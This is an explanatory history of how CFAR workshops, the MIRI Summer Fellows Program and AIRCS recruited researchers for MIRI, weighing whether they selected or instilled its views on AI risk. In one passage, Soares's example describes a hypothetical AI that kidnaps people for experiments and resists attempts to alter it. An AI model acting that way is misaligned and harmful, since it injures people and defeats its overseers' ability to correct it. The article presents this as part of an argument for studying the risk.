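# How CFAR Workshops, Summer Fellowships and AI Risk for Computer Scientists Recruited for MIRI

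## MIRI, CFAR and the question of who was persuaded

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of MIRI, teaches reasoning skills at residential workshops. From 2012 to 2020, MIRI found many of its candidates for research jobs at events that CFAR ran, either alone or with MIRI. Some of these events were general courses in thinking well, while others existed to find people who might work on AI risk.

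Most people at MIRI in those years held the unusual view that AI would probably end in catastrophe unless somebody first solved a very hard problem, and that MIRI was approaching that problem in the right way. The events may have found people who already thought so, or they may have persuaded people who didn't. Which of these happened affects how much weight an outsider should give to the agreement inside MIRI. Most of the evidence comes from people who ran or attended the events.

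### Two organisations and their ties

MIRI dates its founding to 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known researcher, at first assumed that a machine more intelligent than people would also be more moral. He came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem of how to build a very capable AI that pursues the goals its makers intend. Michael Vassar led the institute until 2011, Luke Muehlhauser followed him, and Nate Soares took over in June 2015.

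For some years the institute had done research, trained people in rationality, and held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI (2013) announced that it would now do only research, with an emphasis on mathematics. It had sold the Summit, and the training had gone to CFAR.

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012, according to CFAR's *Mission*. Salamon left a research fellowship at MIRI to become CFAR's executive director. In a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, she wrote that she had taken up the work "initially at Eliezer's suggestion" and had wanted a community in which people working on AI risk would feel less cut off from those around them. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) listed CFAR's launch among the institute's own achievements. A month later, in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser described CFAR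 as a separate charity running entirely on its own funding.

CFAR and MIRI were not very separate. According to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Salamon succeeded Galef as CFAR's president in 2016, and by 2018 she was both CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board. CFAR had its own donors, but Salamon's 2025 post for CFAR attributes a large majority of the donations between 2012 and 2020 to people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI (and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety groups) or because they thought CFAR would help with AI risk in some other way. MIRI also paid CFAR directly. At the end of 2019, CFAR was expecting about $215,000 from MIRI as reimbursement for the two programs they ran together.

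Outside funders understood the arrangement. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $1,035,000 for CFAR over two years. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, it explained that its main interest was in workshops that drew people towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It added that CFAR was particularly keen to increase the number of people available to work on AI risk. It made the grant even though it thought CFAR's management fell below its usual standard.

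CFAR was also sometimes open about this purpose. CFAR (2019) complained that its name led people to think it wanted to make the whole population more rational, when its aim was to spread "a particular set of epistemic norms among a particular set of people". Programs for recruiting and training technical safety researchers had made up about half of its workshop output over the previous two years. It told donors that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who thought that research had little value should lower their estimate of CFAR.

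Even so, recruiting for MIRI involved only a small share of the people who attended CFAR's programs. CFAR ran about sixty multi-day events between 2012 and 2020. Salamon puts total attendance at about 1,900, which counts people once for each event they attended. MIRI could never have hired more than a small fraction of them. Many came to fix their habits or make friends, and the question of who persuaded whom about AI hardly applies to those who never took an interest in it.

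### A worldview in four parts

"MIRI's view" is better treated as four claims, since a recruit could accept some and reject the others.

The first is that machines can become far more intelligent than people and that, if they do, their decisions will shape the future. Soares argued for this in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). The economist Robin Hanson has defended versions of the idea that there is no general intelligence to build, only a collection of special-purpose abilities. Soares replied that people readily master fields their ancestors never met. Others think that a very capable AI would still have to trade with humans and fit into their economy. Soares thought this would hold only until the system had enough of an advantage to take resources without trading. He called the step from intelligence to control the most uncertain in his argument, though he still expected it to hold.

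The second claim is that the result will be bad by default. Soares's example is a machine programmed to carry out whatever plan leads to a future without cancer. The shortest path it finds might include kidnapping people for experiments, and it would resist attempts to alter it because they would slow it down. Such a machine could understand that nobody wanted this and still do it. The opposing view, that greater intelligence brings greater kindness, is close to the one Yudkowsky had started with. "Not beneficial by default" is weaker than "probably catastrophic", and the 2015 text ends with the weaker claim, that the outcome will be either extremely good or extremely bad and people still have to decide which. But MIRI also wrote, in a summary of its posts from 2015 and 2016, that "we consider catastrophic risk scenarios probable". Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called artificial general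 intelligence (AI with roughly the human range of abilities) "a likely cause of existential catastrophes".

Third, the problem is hard, in part because nobody can yet say exactly what it is. Soares illustrated this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. There is no need to fear that AlphaGo will take over the world, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some of the dangers begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not explain to his own satisfaction what that means. He thought words like "optimization" and "aiming" were similarly hard to pin down. He also expected that even very successful work on making current systems more robust would still leave a powerful AI too opaque to align.

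The last claim is that MIRI's way of working is the right response. Soares called it "deconfusion", by which he meant improving one's concepts until one can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the better concepts that mathematicians had worked out long before. MIRI hoped to develop such concepts for AI. Soares quoted Salamon as saying that without this idea MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane", but that with it they looked like a direct attempt at the critical thing.

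Some informed people accepted the earlier claims without accepting the last. Open Philanthropy listed risks from advanced AI among its focus areas in its account of the 2016 grant, and it had guessed that helping MIRI recruit might be quite valuable. It lowered that estimate substantially after evaluating MIRI's work, though it remained quite unsure. A programmer at a workshop could have reached the same view.

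So the question of persuasion has to be asked separately for each claim. By 2018 anyone could learn the first two from a book, and Soares remarked that a fourteen-year-old could now pick up *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and skip years of muddle. But he had found it "not trivial to transmit the full idea" of deconfusion, and he invited readers who wanted to go further into the inadequacy of today's concepts to discuss it at one of the AI workshops. If the events changed minds, it was more likely about MIRI's particular approach than about whether AI might be dangerous. This is a guess from the texts, and participants' testimony would have to confirm it.

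MIRI's public position is now starker than anything in these earlier texts. MIRI's *The Problem* says its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 percent unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. In its plans for 2026, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as finding ways to halt the development of superintelligence and taking them to policymakers. It would be a mistake to assume that someone who came to a workshop in 2016 held that position.

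### Three kinds of event

CFAR's standard event was the mainline workshop, a retreat of about four and a half days for some twenty-five guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. Guests took classes in reasoning techniques and applied them to problems in their own lives. The workshop cost about $3,900 and was not specifically about AI. But Salamon recalled in her post for CFAR that the participants she had thought most worth attention and a second invitation were mostly those who might do good AI safety work and those likely to donate or spread the culture. To her, potential for AI safety work meant mathematical or programming ability plus "thinking in MIRI-ish ways".

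The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), which began in 2015, was longer and combined rationality training with work on MIRI's research problems. From 2018 to 2020, MIRI and CFAR also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), four- to five-day workshops for programmers and other technical people, with all expenses paid. CFAR said the workshops were meant to "recruit and train", but that description doesn't show how much of each they did.

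### Selection and instilling

Agreement among people at MIRI is the result of *selection* if those who already agreed were the ones who applied, got in, got the job or stayed. It is the result of *instilling* if a program changed what they believed, whether by argument or by social influence. If one programmer in fifty holds MIRI's view, an organiser who filters a thousand programmers perfectly ends up with twenty believers without changing anyone's mind. On the last day, this group looks the same as one produced by an organiser who converted twenty doubters.

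Telling them apart requires looking at the route people took. Agreement can enter that route at five points: who applies, who gets admitted, what changes during the event, who gets hired, and what happens on the job, including who leaves.

Selection began before anyone applied. Soares told potential recruits in 2018 that if MIRI's earlier theories did not excite them, its new work probably would not either. One of those theories concerned how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which probably put off most programmers. Admission narrowed the group further. On its web page for *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* (AIRCS), MIRI explained that it drew participants largely from communities "whose thinking styles strike us as well-suited to these problems", and gave enthusiasts of functional programming as its example. MIRI was therefore selecting for a style of thought, which a person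 can have without ever having considered AI risk. Any such participant who came to share MIRI's beliefs about AI risk must have acquired them later.

Some of them may have come from the event itself. Many participants told CFAR that a workshop had somehow made them comfortable with seriously considering work on alignment. CFAR admitted that it did not understand the mechanism well, and that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened otherwise. Becoming comfortable with a career is also different from adopting a belief. A participant might have believed for years that AI was dangerous but only met people who treated working on the problem as normal after coming to a workshop.

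MIRI's hiring selected almost directly for belief in its approach. Soares wrote that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" in research taste and had lately been able to relax this somewhat. He thought that, apart from wanting humanity to survive, most of his colleagues were probably united by a taste for getting the foundations right, and that many of them "came in with this taste". He was describing selection, though he also headed MIRI and was writing to attract applicants.

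Working at MIRI could also harden a new researcher's belief without anybody intending it. New researchers spend every day among people who hold the view, and from 2018 MIRI kept most of its new results internal by default. Soares listed less feedback from outside researchers among the drawbacks of that policy. People who come to disagree may also leave, which makes those who remain look more unanimous than the original group was. But departures alone are poor evidence of disagreement. Of the thirteen long-term employees who had left CFAR by the end of 2019, five gave burnout as a substantial part of the reason.

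How people came to a belief matters partly because outsiders may treat the number of people who hold it as evidence. Twenty people who study a question separately and reach the same answer provide some evidence for it. Twenty people provide much less if an employer chose them because they gave that answer, or if they picked it up from one another over five days in a house by the sea. The route also matters to the participants. Someone who reached a belief alone at home had nothing to gain from it, but someone who reached it at a workshop may have been talking to people who could offer them a job, and might find it hard to say afterwards whether the argument or the prospect of a job had persuaded them.

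The history of MIRI's recruiting can show how much its staff's agreement should count as a further reason to believe its claims about AI, but it can't settle whether those claims are true. A prospective employer can persuade people of something true, and people can also reach a false belief on their own. A good physics course instils beliefs in nearly everyone who takes it, and nobody thinks less of physics for that. Finding out whether MIRI was right requires examining its arguments.

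## 2008 to 2014: visiting fellows, rationality camps and the first research workshops

Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky published several hundred essays, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, a community site where readers could post their own essays. The main body of this writing, known as the Sequences, covers probability, self-deception, the philosophy of mind and, in places, AI. Some readers who liked it asked how they could help the Singularity Institute, which did not yet have a formal program for finding staff.

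### Fellows and campers

The institute, then abbreviated SIAI, had summer interns by 2008. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers lived in a house in Santa Clara and worked on its projects. That December, in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), Salamon invited more people to come at any time of year. She wanted people who could get things done, seriously aspired to rationality, and were passionate about reducing existential risk, meaning the risk that something wipes out humanity. The last requirement selected for a belief, though not yet one about AI. A Swedish software developer who had spent five weeks there that summer told prospective applicants that they didn't have to agree with the institute and that any disagreements would be thoroughly discussed.

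Stays lasted from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), and the institute covered flights, room and board. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the program, and some of Murray's colleagues. Karnofsky (2011) recorded that the program cost about $15,000 a month. The staff told him the program was mostly a way to have interesting people around for a few months, and that it had almost paid for itself in donations. They also listed "evangelism" among the institute's main activities, meaning getting more people interested and preparing for a future research team.

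Some readers needed a conversation before they acted. One physics graduate student, already a popular writer on LessWrong, recalled Salamon explaining that with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions for certain. The student asked the physics department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara. As the student remembered it, Salamon took the danger for granted and argued about how much one person's help is worth. Muehlhauser also came as a visiting fellow and was soon running the institute.

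The fellows program ended in March 2011, and a ten-week camp replaced it that summer. In *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011), the institute promised that participants would rise, meditate, cook, study and exercise together six days a week. Applicants had to have read at least some of the Sequences, and the organisers warned that they might turn away anyone who arrived without doing the assigned reading. One commenter wrote that such immersion has "unfortunately cultic effects" and that people should know the details before agreeing to it. A participant described the camp's opening classes in *The first four days* (2011).

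A shorter camp ran just before it, from 28 May to 4 June. Its announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), recommended reading at least twenty posts from the Sequences first. The institute received 112 applications for just over twenty places. Of the sixteen three-hour sessions on the draft timetable, eight were on rationality, five on social skills such as body language and fashion, and three on AI and other existential risks. Salamon planned to split the class in two for AI risk by how much people already knew, so she evidently expected some to know little. The institute paid for the week because it hoped to find people who would do or fund the research it thought necessary, or use their influence in some other way.

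The organisers tried to measure the camp's effect on participants' success in life. They gave participants and a control group a long survey about income, happiness, anxiety and friendships, and planned to repeat it a year later. A question about AI before and after the camp would have been more useful for working out who persuaded whom.

Three more camps took place in 2012, two lasting three days and one lasting eight. The title, now *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), no longer included "existential risk". Participants could talk to people from the Singularity Institute about philanthropy, but this was "entirely optional".

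### Why CFAR became a separate organisation

These camps grew into CFAR, which separated from the Singularity Institute as part of the institute's turn to research. Muehlhauser wrote in the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* that twelve years spent mostly on building a movement had produced a community large enough to hire researchers from.

Salamon later recalled that she and her colleagues had first hoped to make millions of people more rational, or at least hundreds of thousands, through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on sunk costs (the mistake of persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it) that would teach a group the skill even if the person reading it aloud had little understanding of the subject. But by the 2012 camps, Salamon said, the plan was mostly to teach people who were unusually easy to teach because they cared, would practise,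 and could pay for a workshop.

She said she preferred this partly because she thought she knew how to run good camps but had few good ideas for reaching the public. She also liked the idea of CFAR being funded by the people it taught, because it would then answer to them rather than to a donor who wanted other people to think differently. She has since called this ironic, given who later funded CFAR while it taught hobbyists who hadn't necessarily come because of AI.

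Salamon has also admitted that CFAR's fundraising posts encouraged the mistaken idea that it wanted to reach the whole public. People praised CFAR and gave it money when it sounded as though it would do everything, and she didn't change course.

Leah, who taught and developed classes at CFAR for a year in its early days, remembered that some of her colleagues worked there because they thought it was the best thing they could do about existential risk. That wasn't her reason, and she said existential risk therefore had much less influence on how she thought about the curriculum, whom to recruit and what counted as a good result. She used to tell people that she taught defensive driving for the brain. She thought a participant had done well if they left more comfortable with uncertainty and better able to take on ambitious projects. Her testimony makes it hard to treat the early workshops as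 a single effort at persuasion, since participants could spend hours in class with a teacher who had no stake in what they thought about AI.

### The research workshops

MIRI's own workshops were much closer to job interviews. The institute tried the format in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz worked for a week on one mathematical problem. They produced the main result of a paper on how a formal language can describe, to a close approximation, the probability that its own sentences are true.

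Five more workshops followed in 2013. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser gave the workshops' first aim as identifying researchers to hire, ahead of introducing others to the research and making progress on it. The April workshop lasted three weeks and had twelve participants, but only five stayed throughout. The other four workshops lasted a week each and had between eight and thirteen participants.

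Much of the work concerned what MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that will follow the same rule with the same system. A general way to approve the successor would be to prove that anything the successor proves safe is safe. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI therefore can't trust its successor's proofs in general. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation's system has to be weaker than the last.

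Löb's theorem also helps with another problem from the workshops, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Patrick LaVictoire and his co-authors considered programs that can read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, two such programs find the proof and cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever.

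Muehlhauser pointed out that people who didn't fear AI could still work on many of MIRI's problems because they found them interesting as mathematics or philosophy. But he had noticed that the people who had contributed most were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Those who weren't could work all day on something close to what MIRI wanted without producing anything it could use. If he was right, MIRI had a reason to prefer people who shared its concerns, even if it didn't care about agreement for its own sake.

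Thirty-five researchers attended MIRI's workshops in 2013. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above, and almost all were under thirty. Between June and December MIRI received 227 serious applications for future workshops. By the time of the review it had processed 180 and judged sixty applicants promising. Twenty-three of the sixty came to a workshop that year. Before then, MIRI had little or no contact with about half of the twenty-three, though they may well have been reading its work for years.

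At the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher. MIRI (2014) announced in March that it had hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who both started in April. Fallenstein had studied mathematics in Vienna, written about logical uncertainty on LessWrong, and attended four workshops. LaVictoire joined in March 2015, bringing the number of full-time researchers to four.

MIRI held only one research workshop in 2014, which it had planned for May. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser explained that researchers had needed time to write up their results and that he had wanted to concentrate on recruiting. About 85 people attended at least one session of MIRIx, a network of local groups that studied MIRI's research problems, and several researchers visited Berkeley for days or weeks. The confidence of December 2012 proved premature, as MIRI had begun 2014 with "very few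 people available to do the work" and its research staff grew more slowly than Muehlhauser had hoped.

### How Nate Soares came to MIRI

Soares described his own route in *On saving the world* (2014). At fourteen, dismayed to learn how the American government works, he decided to save the world by designing better institutions. He kept at this for about nine years, through a degree, three technology startups and a job as a software engineer at Google. By then he was convinced that society neglects its most important problems, and that little can hold back a strong intelligence. But he had never considered risks to human survival, and he vaguely assumed that an AI would seek out good values.

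He came across LessWrong while researching a website of his own about clear thinking. At first he read only the essays on ideas he already had. When he read further, he recognised someone struggling, as he had, to explain an idea to people who reject the conclusion before hearing the steps. This resemblance, "above all else", made him pay attention. He gave up his assumption about good values easily because he was a moral relativist. He had been close to the first of the four claims in MIRI's worldview before he read anything by Yudkowsky, and he came to the second by reading.

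He knew that learning about AI risk from Yudkowsky had biased him towards Yudkowsky's view, so he tried to undo the effect by reasoning from the beginning, and he read and weighed evidence for many months. By July 2013, he "came to agree with MIRI's conclusions." He didn't list those conclusions, so it's unclear what he thought of MIRI's methods at that point. He then studied logic and decision theory, working through much of MIRI's list of recommended textbooks. In December he attended a workshop, where he impressed MIRI with his writing, among other things, and about four months later he had the job.

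Soares mentions no event or conversation with MIRI's staff that changed his mind. He was writing for LessWrong at about the time MIRI hired him, so he might well have played up his independence. But MIRI's announcement confirms that he did the reading before he came to the workshop. He agreed in July, five months before that workshop.

### Reading as a filter and as persuasion

Few candidates probably prepared as hard as Soares, but many had read hundreds of pages before they met anyone from the institute, which supports selection as an explanation. Nobody was paying people to finish the Sequences, so readers who found them wrong or tiresome could stop. Most sceptics would have dropped out long before applying, leaving the camps and workshops to choose among people who had liked the writing.

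The objection is that the writing itself instilled the view. Soares began with a vague trust in intelligent machines and lost it through reading. The institute's staff hoped for this effect. In the discussion under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, a commenter who was evidently Yudkowsky wrote that reading LessWrong from start to finish should be enough for an intelligent person to dismiss the existing projects to build general AI, and that anything beyond that was "public relations". MIRI called Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a "surprisingly effective outreach tool".

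The objection is probably right about where many recruits got their beliefs, but a reader at home has more time than a workshop guest to look for counterarguments. How persuasive the essays were also depends on what share of readers finished them unconvinced, which nobody knows. If a third of those who started the essays came to agree, the essays were very persuasive, but if only one in a thousand did, most of those who agreed were people who, like Soares, already nearly held these views.

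In either case, a shared reading list makes the agreement inside MIRI weaker evidence. Recruits who learned the argument from the same essays may each have checked it carefully, but all of them could have missed a good objection that the essays left out.

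## 2015 to 2017: the summer fellows program and CFAR's turn to AI safety

Interest in AI safety grew quickly in 2014 and 2015. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. According to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), the response to both suggested that MIRI could afford to expand its research team sooner than planned. How much sooner depended on its summer 2015 fundraiser. The fundraiser was MIRI's most successful yet, so it had money to hire researchers and needed ways to meet them.

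### Two or three weeks with MIRI

In July 2015 CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a three-week course intended to make participants better at alignment research. The organisers admitted that it was a last-minute idea and that they had considered waiting a year. They would go ahead only if they found at least fourteen good participants, which they soon did. The program was free, and anyone could request an admissions interview by filling in a two-minute form. The organisers looked for mathematical talent and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They expected participants' knowledge of the Sequences to vary widely, whereas the 2011 boot camp had required participants to have read them.

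The organisers said they couldn't have planned such a program a year earlier, when most people didn't yet take concerns about AI risk seriously. One reader asked why that mattered, since most people who wanted to come had probably cared about AI risk before it became respectable. An organiser replied that many mathematically able people had become interested only recently, and that some of them had applied. If so, the program was selecting applicants whom a book or a conference, rather than MIRI's events, had already persuaded.

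Later programs were a little shorter. *AI Summer Fellows Program* announced an edition of that name from 27 June to 14 July, in which each participant would work with MIRI researchers and 20 to 24 other participants. A MIRI staff member interviewed the finalists. The fifth program ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Applications closed at the end of March, interviews followed in the first half of April, and applicants received decisions by the end of the month. The organisers provided food and lodging, and asked participants to stay on site and not to come if they had a major deadline just afterwards.

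The 2019 program had four aims. Participants would learn to understand their own minds well enough to allow for their biases and act on the values they endorsed. They would practise asking why they held their beliefs, particularly about the future of AI, and noticing gaps in explanations that felt complete. The organisers considered this part of deconfusion, the skill at the centre of MIRI's approach. Participants would also learn what the leading people in the field disagreed about, and why the same problem can look urgent or unimportant depending on one's assumptions. Finally, they would practise doing original research and explaining the results to others. The program began with an overview of CFAR's classes and a broad introduction to "the MIRI perspective on AI safety", then gave participants several days to work on open questions with MIRI's staff.

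MSFP clearly selected people who already held some of MIRI's views, and also instilled some. The organisers wanted mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers who were already serious about making technical progress on alignment, so few applicants can have doubted that advanced AI might be dangerous. By 2019 they were looking especially for people interested in embedded agency, MIRI's name for the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. People with that interest had probably been reading MIRI's work. But participants then spent two weeks learning how MIRI thought, from people who hoped to hire some of them. Of MIRI's four claims, the program selected for belief in the first two and taught the last.

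The organisers didn't hide this, and university departments do much the same when they invite promising students to a summer school. But a department usually has some professors who think their colleagues are wasting their time. MSFP's participants studied the main disagreements in the field, but a list of aims can't show how well MIRI's staff argued for positions they rejected.

In August 2016, MIRI (2016) named one MSFP participant who was to join its core research team, Abram Demski, who was finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California. He had also taken part in MIRI's Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI. Mihaly Barasz, one of the four people at the experimental workshop of November 2012, also planned to join later. MIRI had therefore had ample time to watch both men work, which helps explain why it wanted them. It is not clear from this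 history when they came to agree with MIRI.

### CFAR changes its mission

MSFP was openly for MIRI's benefit, whereas CFAR's ordinary workshops were for anyone. CFAR had described itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it would help people think better whatever they wanted to achieve. It gave this up on 3 December 2016, when Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would try to improve the thinking of the fairly small groups of people tackling existential risk, and that it cared about AI safety in particular.

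She began with Bostrom's view that general AI would be an enormously big deal if anyone invented it. She argued that making it safe was a research problem and that nobody yet had an opinion that would solve it if everyone else adopted it, so getting more people to say they supported AI safety would not help much. She thought the field lacked people who could think well, alone and together. CFAR had looked for a highly competent group that was already handling the problem and hadn't found one. It had found students and researchers in AI who wanted to think better, effective altruists who were choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to know how thinking works, and it would concentrate on them.

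Salamon then said that CFAR, like everyone else, thought its own views were right, and was tempted to persuade people to drop their own models of AI safety strategy and adopt the ones it favoured. She promised that CFAR would instead spread "general-purpose thinking skills, not our current opinions".

Salamon called this "Brier boosting", as opposed to the "signal boosting" of a campaign that repeats a message. A Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 50 percent forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.25, and a 40 percent forecast scores 0.36. A commenter, Jonah Sinick, pointed out that lower scores are better, so boosting them would make people worse at forecasting. Salamon told another commenter that the name was just a pun.

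A weather forecaster soon learns whether it rained, but nobody could score a CFAR graduate's forecasts about superintelligence in time to find out whether the classes had helped. If the classes merely moved graduates closer to CFAR's opinions, the graduates and their teachers might not notice.

The promise was also limited to CFAR's opinions about strategy. It didn't cover the importance of AI, which was a premise of the whole plan. Salamon explained in a footnote that "we believe" meant only that CFAR would act as though something were true, and that individual staff could believe whatever the evidence led them to. A guest who doubted that AI mattered might still have noticed that CFAR was acting as though it did.

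It is hard to say how much changed in practice. A reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, which appeared around the same time, asked for the results of AI workshops that CFAR had already held, including one for machine learning researchers and one on AI safety strategy. Another person remembered CFAR describing a similar but broader plan at an effective altruism conference in 2014. CFAR would bring together people who were rational, altruistic or competent in different degrees, in the hope that they would pick up these qualities from one another.

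On 16 December, Zolayvar (2016) wrote in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* that CFAR had revised its mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon responded that she wanted a button for marking a question as wrong. She wanted "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" from CFAR, but admitted that she hadn't worked out how to say this clearly.

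### What readers objected to

Some readers wanted the public workshops to continue. Salamon told them that the workshops would, at least for now, and that CFAR would probably spend about as much time developing them as before. Her reasons were that an independent community of people interested in rationality was good for the subject and that CFAR still needed the fees.

Others worried about who would come to the workshops. In the thread under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, someone who had greatly enjoyed that year's May workshop wrote that they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". They were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work on AI but prepared to be convinced, and they doubted that they were the only one. Their comment is evidence that the mainline workshops attracted people who didn't share MIRI's view. If such people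 stopped coming, CFAR's graduates would agree with one another more even if nobody had changed their mind.

Nine days after the announcement, Salamon replied to critics in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). A reader there described how CFAR had drawn people to the San Francisco area who became interested in AI risk after they arrived. The reader summed this up as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk) and expected it to become harder. Another reader, who supported the change, preferred people who were useful to the cause from the start, and answered that this was fine as long as those who still came "are selected harder for being relevant to AI safety".

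A more sympathetic critic, who thought AI safety was important, feared that guests would feel even more pressure to accept the community's consensus on it without thinking it through. The critic suggested leaving CFAR as it was and starting a separate organisation for AI. Salamon doubted that there was enough money or staff for two good organisations. But she agreed that framing mattered, so she deleted a note from her post that contained the words "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety". She also said that Galef would launch Convergence, a small project within CFAR that would hold structured conversations about disagreements and take no position on AI. The critic welcomed this but still thought that outsiders would suspect a hidden purpose behind any class that an AI safety organisation taught, whatever its teachers intended.

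In a follow-up post, Salamon made a fuller promise about how CFAR would treat its guests. CFAR would give them all the information they would want, including information that it thought misleading or that might lead them to the "wrong" conclusion. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers regardless of those thinkers' views, and it would do nothing to them that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known".

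That last condition is a good test of whether an event persuades people fairly, because a sound argument works just as well on someone who knows the speaker hopes to convince them, and flattery usually doesn't. But the condition applies only after a guest arrives. Salamon also wrote, in a passage that readers quoted under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, that CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality equally and had to ask who could both learn better thinking skills there and use them to do more for AI safety. So CFAR promised not to push its guests towards a conclusion, but it chose them for what they might do about AI.

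A lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 minicamps thought this choice would damage the teaching. If CFAR's staff worked almost entirely with people concerned about AI risk and then spent their evenings with the same people, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the ways of reasoning that supported that concern. People who worry about AI might also think alike in other ways, and CFAR would miss what it could have learned from everyone else. The lawyer did not object to special seminars for AI researchers, only to making them CFAR's mission. The lawyer also asked how CFAR would know if it was failing, since it had no clear measure like the temperature readings that people working on global warming can check.

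One reply was that people can make more ambitious plans together if each knows the others are committed to AI safety, and that an organisation claiming to be neutral can't give them that assurance. This is a reasonable argument for selection, but it supports the lawyer's point, because a group that can rely on all its members' commitment has few people who might notice that the commitment is mistaken.

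Other replies concerned CFAR's results. The physicist Max Tegmark and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn had attended CFAR workshops, and they and several other graduates had helped found FLI and organise the Puerto Rico conference. Elon Musk had since pledged $10 million to AI safety. One commenter argued that CFAR would therefore have done a lot for AI safety even if all of MIRI's work proved worthless. CFAR could devote itself to training people to work on AI safety while doing little to find staff for MIRI.

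Commenters also argued about whose thinking needed help. One could easily imagine AI researchers dismissing the danger to avoid admitting that their own work was dangerous. Another could just as easily imagine a safety researcher exaggerating the danger, because without it "they would be a nobody working on a non-problem". Both suspicions are plausible, but CFAR was better placed to act on the first, because its staff met AI researchers as students, while the safety researchers were often colleagues and friends.

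The harshest comment accused CFAR of having planned this all along and waiting until enough people liked it. In a follow-up post, Salamon admitted that Smith and Galef had joined her in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation, and that she thought she had "goofed this up". She blamed poor planning, not deviousness, and compared her mistakes to telling a friend that a project will be ready by Tuesday and then not finishing it. The record of those years fits her explanation reasonably well. CFAR was already running programs for AI researchers in public, which suggests it wasn't hiding its interest in AI, but its claim to be neutral had become less accurate each year.

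### Who got noticed and who paid

In October 2021 a former CFAR staff member wrote that CFAR had "kept its eyes out" at its regular programs for promising people who might want to get more involved with MIRI. The comment was part of a reply to a reader who couldn't understand how the two organisations were related. Another person had guessed that CFAR was about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI, and Salamon had replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. According to the former staff member, CFAR was mostly not a funnel into MIRI from 2015 to 2018, judging by its total effort, the programs it ran and what it taught in them. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was an exception. In this account, recruiting became central only after that, with the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops.

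In her December 2025 post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that she was frightened of AI "all the time". At workshops she tried to put this aside and take an interest in the guests, but she was also there to make progress on AI risk, so she favoured those who thought "in MIRI-ish ways" or might give money. She was too tired to care much about guests who knew how to make things or do research in ways that CFAR didn't. She also thought that she and other leaders had taught the graduates' community to judge people by the same narrow standard.

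Instructors who scouted in this way began by noticing mathematicians who already had MIRI-ish habits of thought, not by teaching them those habits in four days. But mathematicians who were invited back spent more time with people who believed in MIRI's work, and could come to share that belief. Salamon said that many guests had come wanting CFAR to change them, such as by making them better effective altruists, and that the staff had presented themselves as having more authority than she now thinks they deserved. Guests who wanted this could have learned what the staff valued by seeing who got their attention, even without attending a class on AI.

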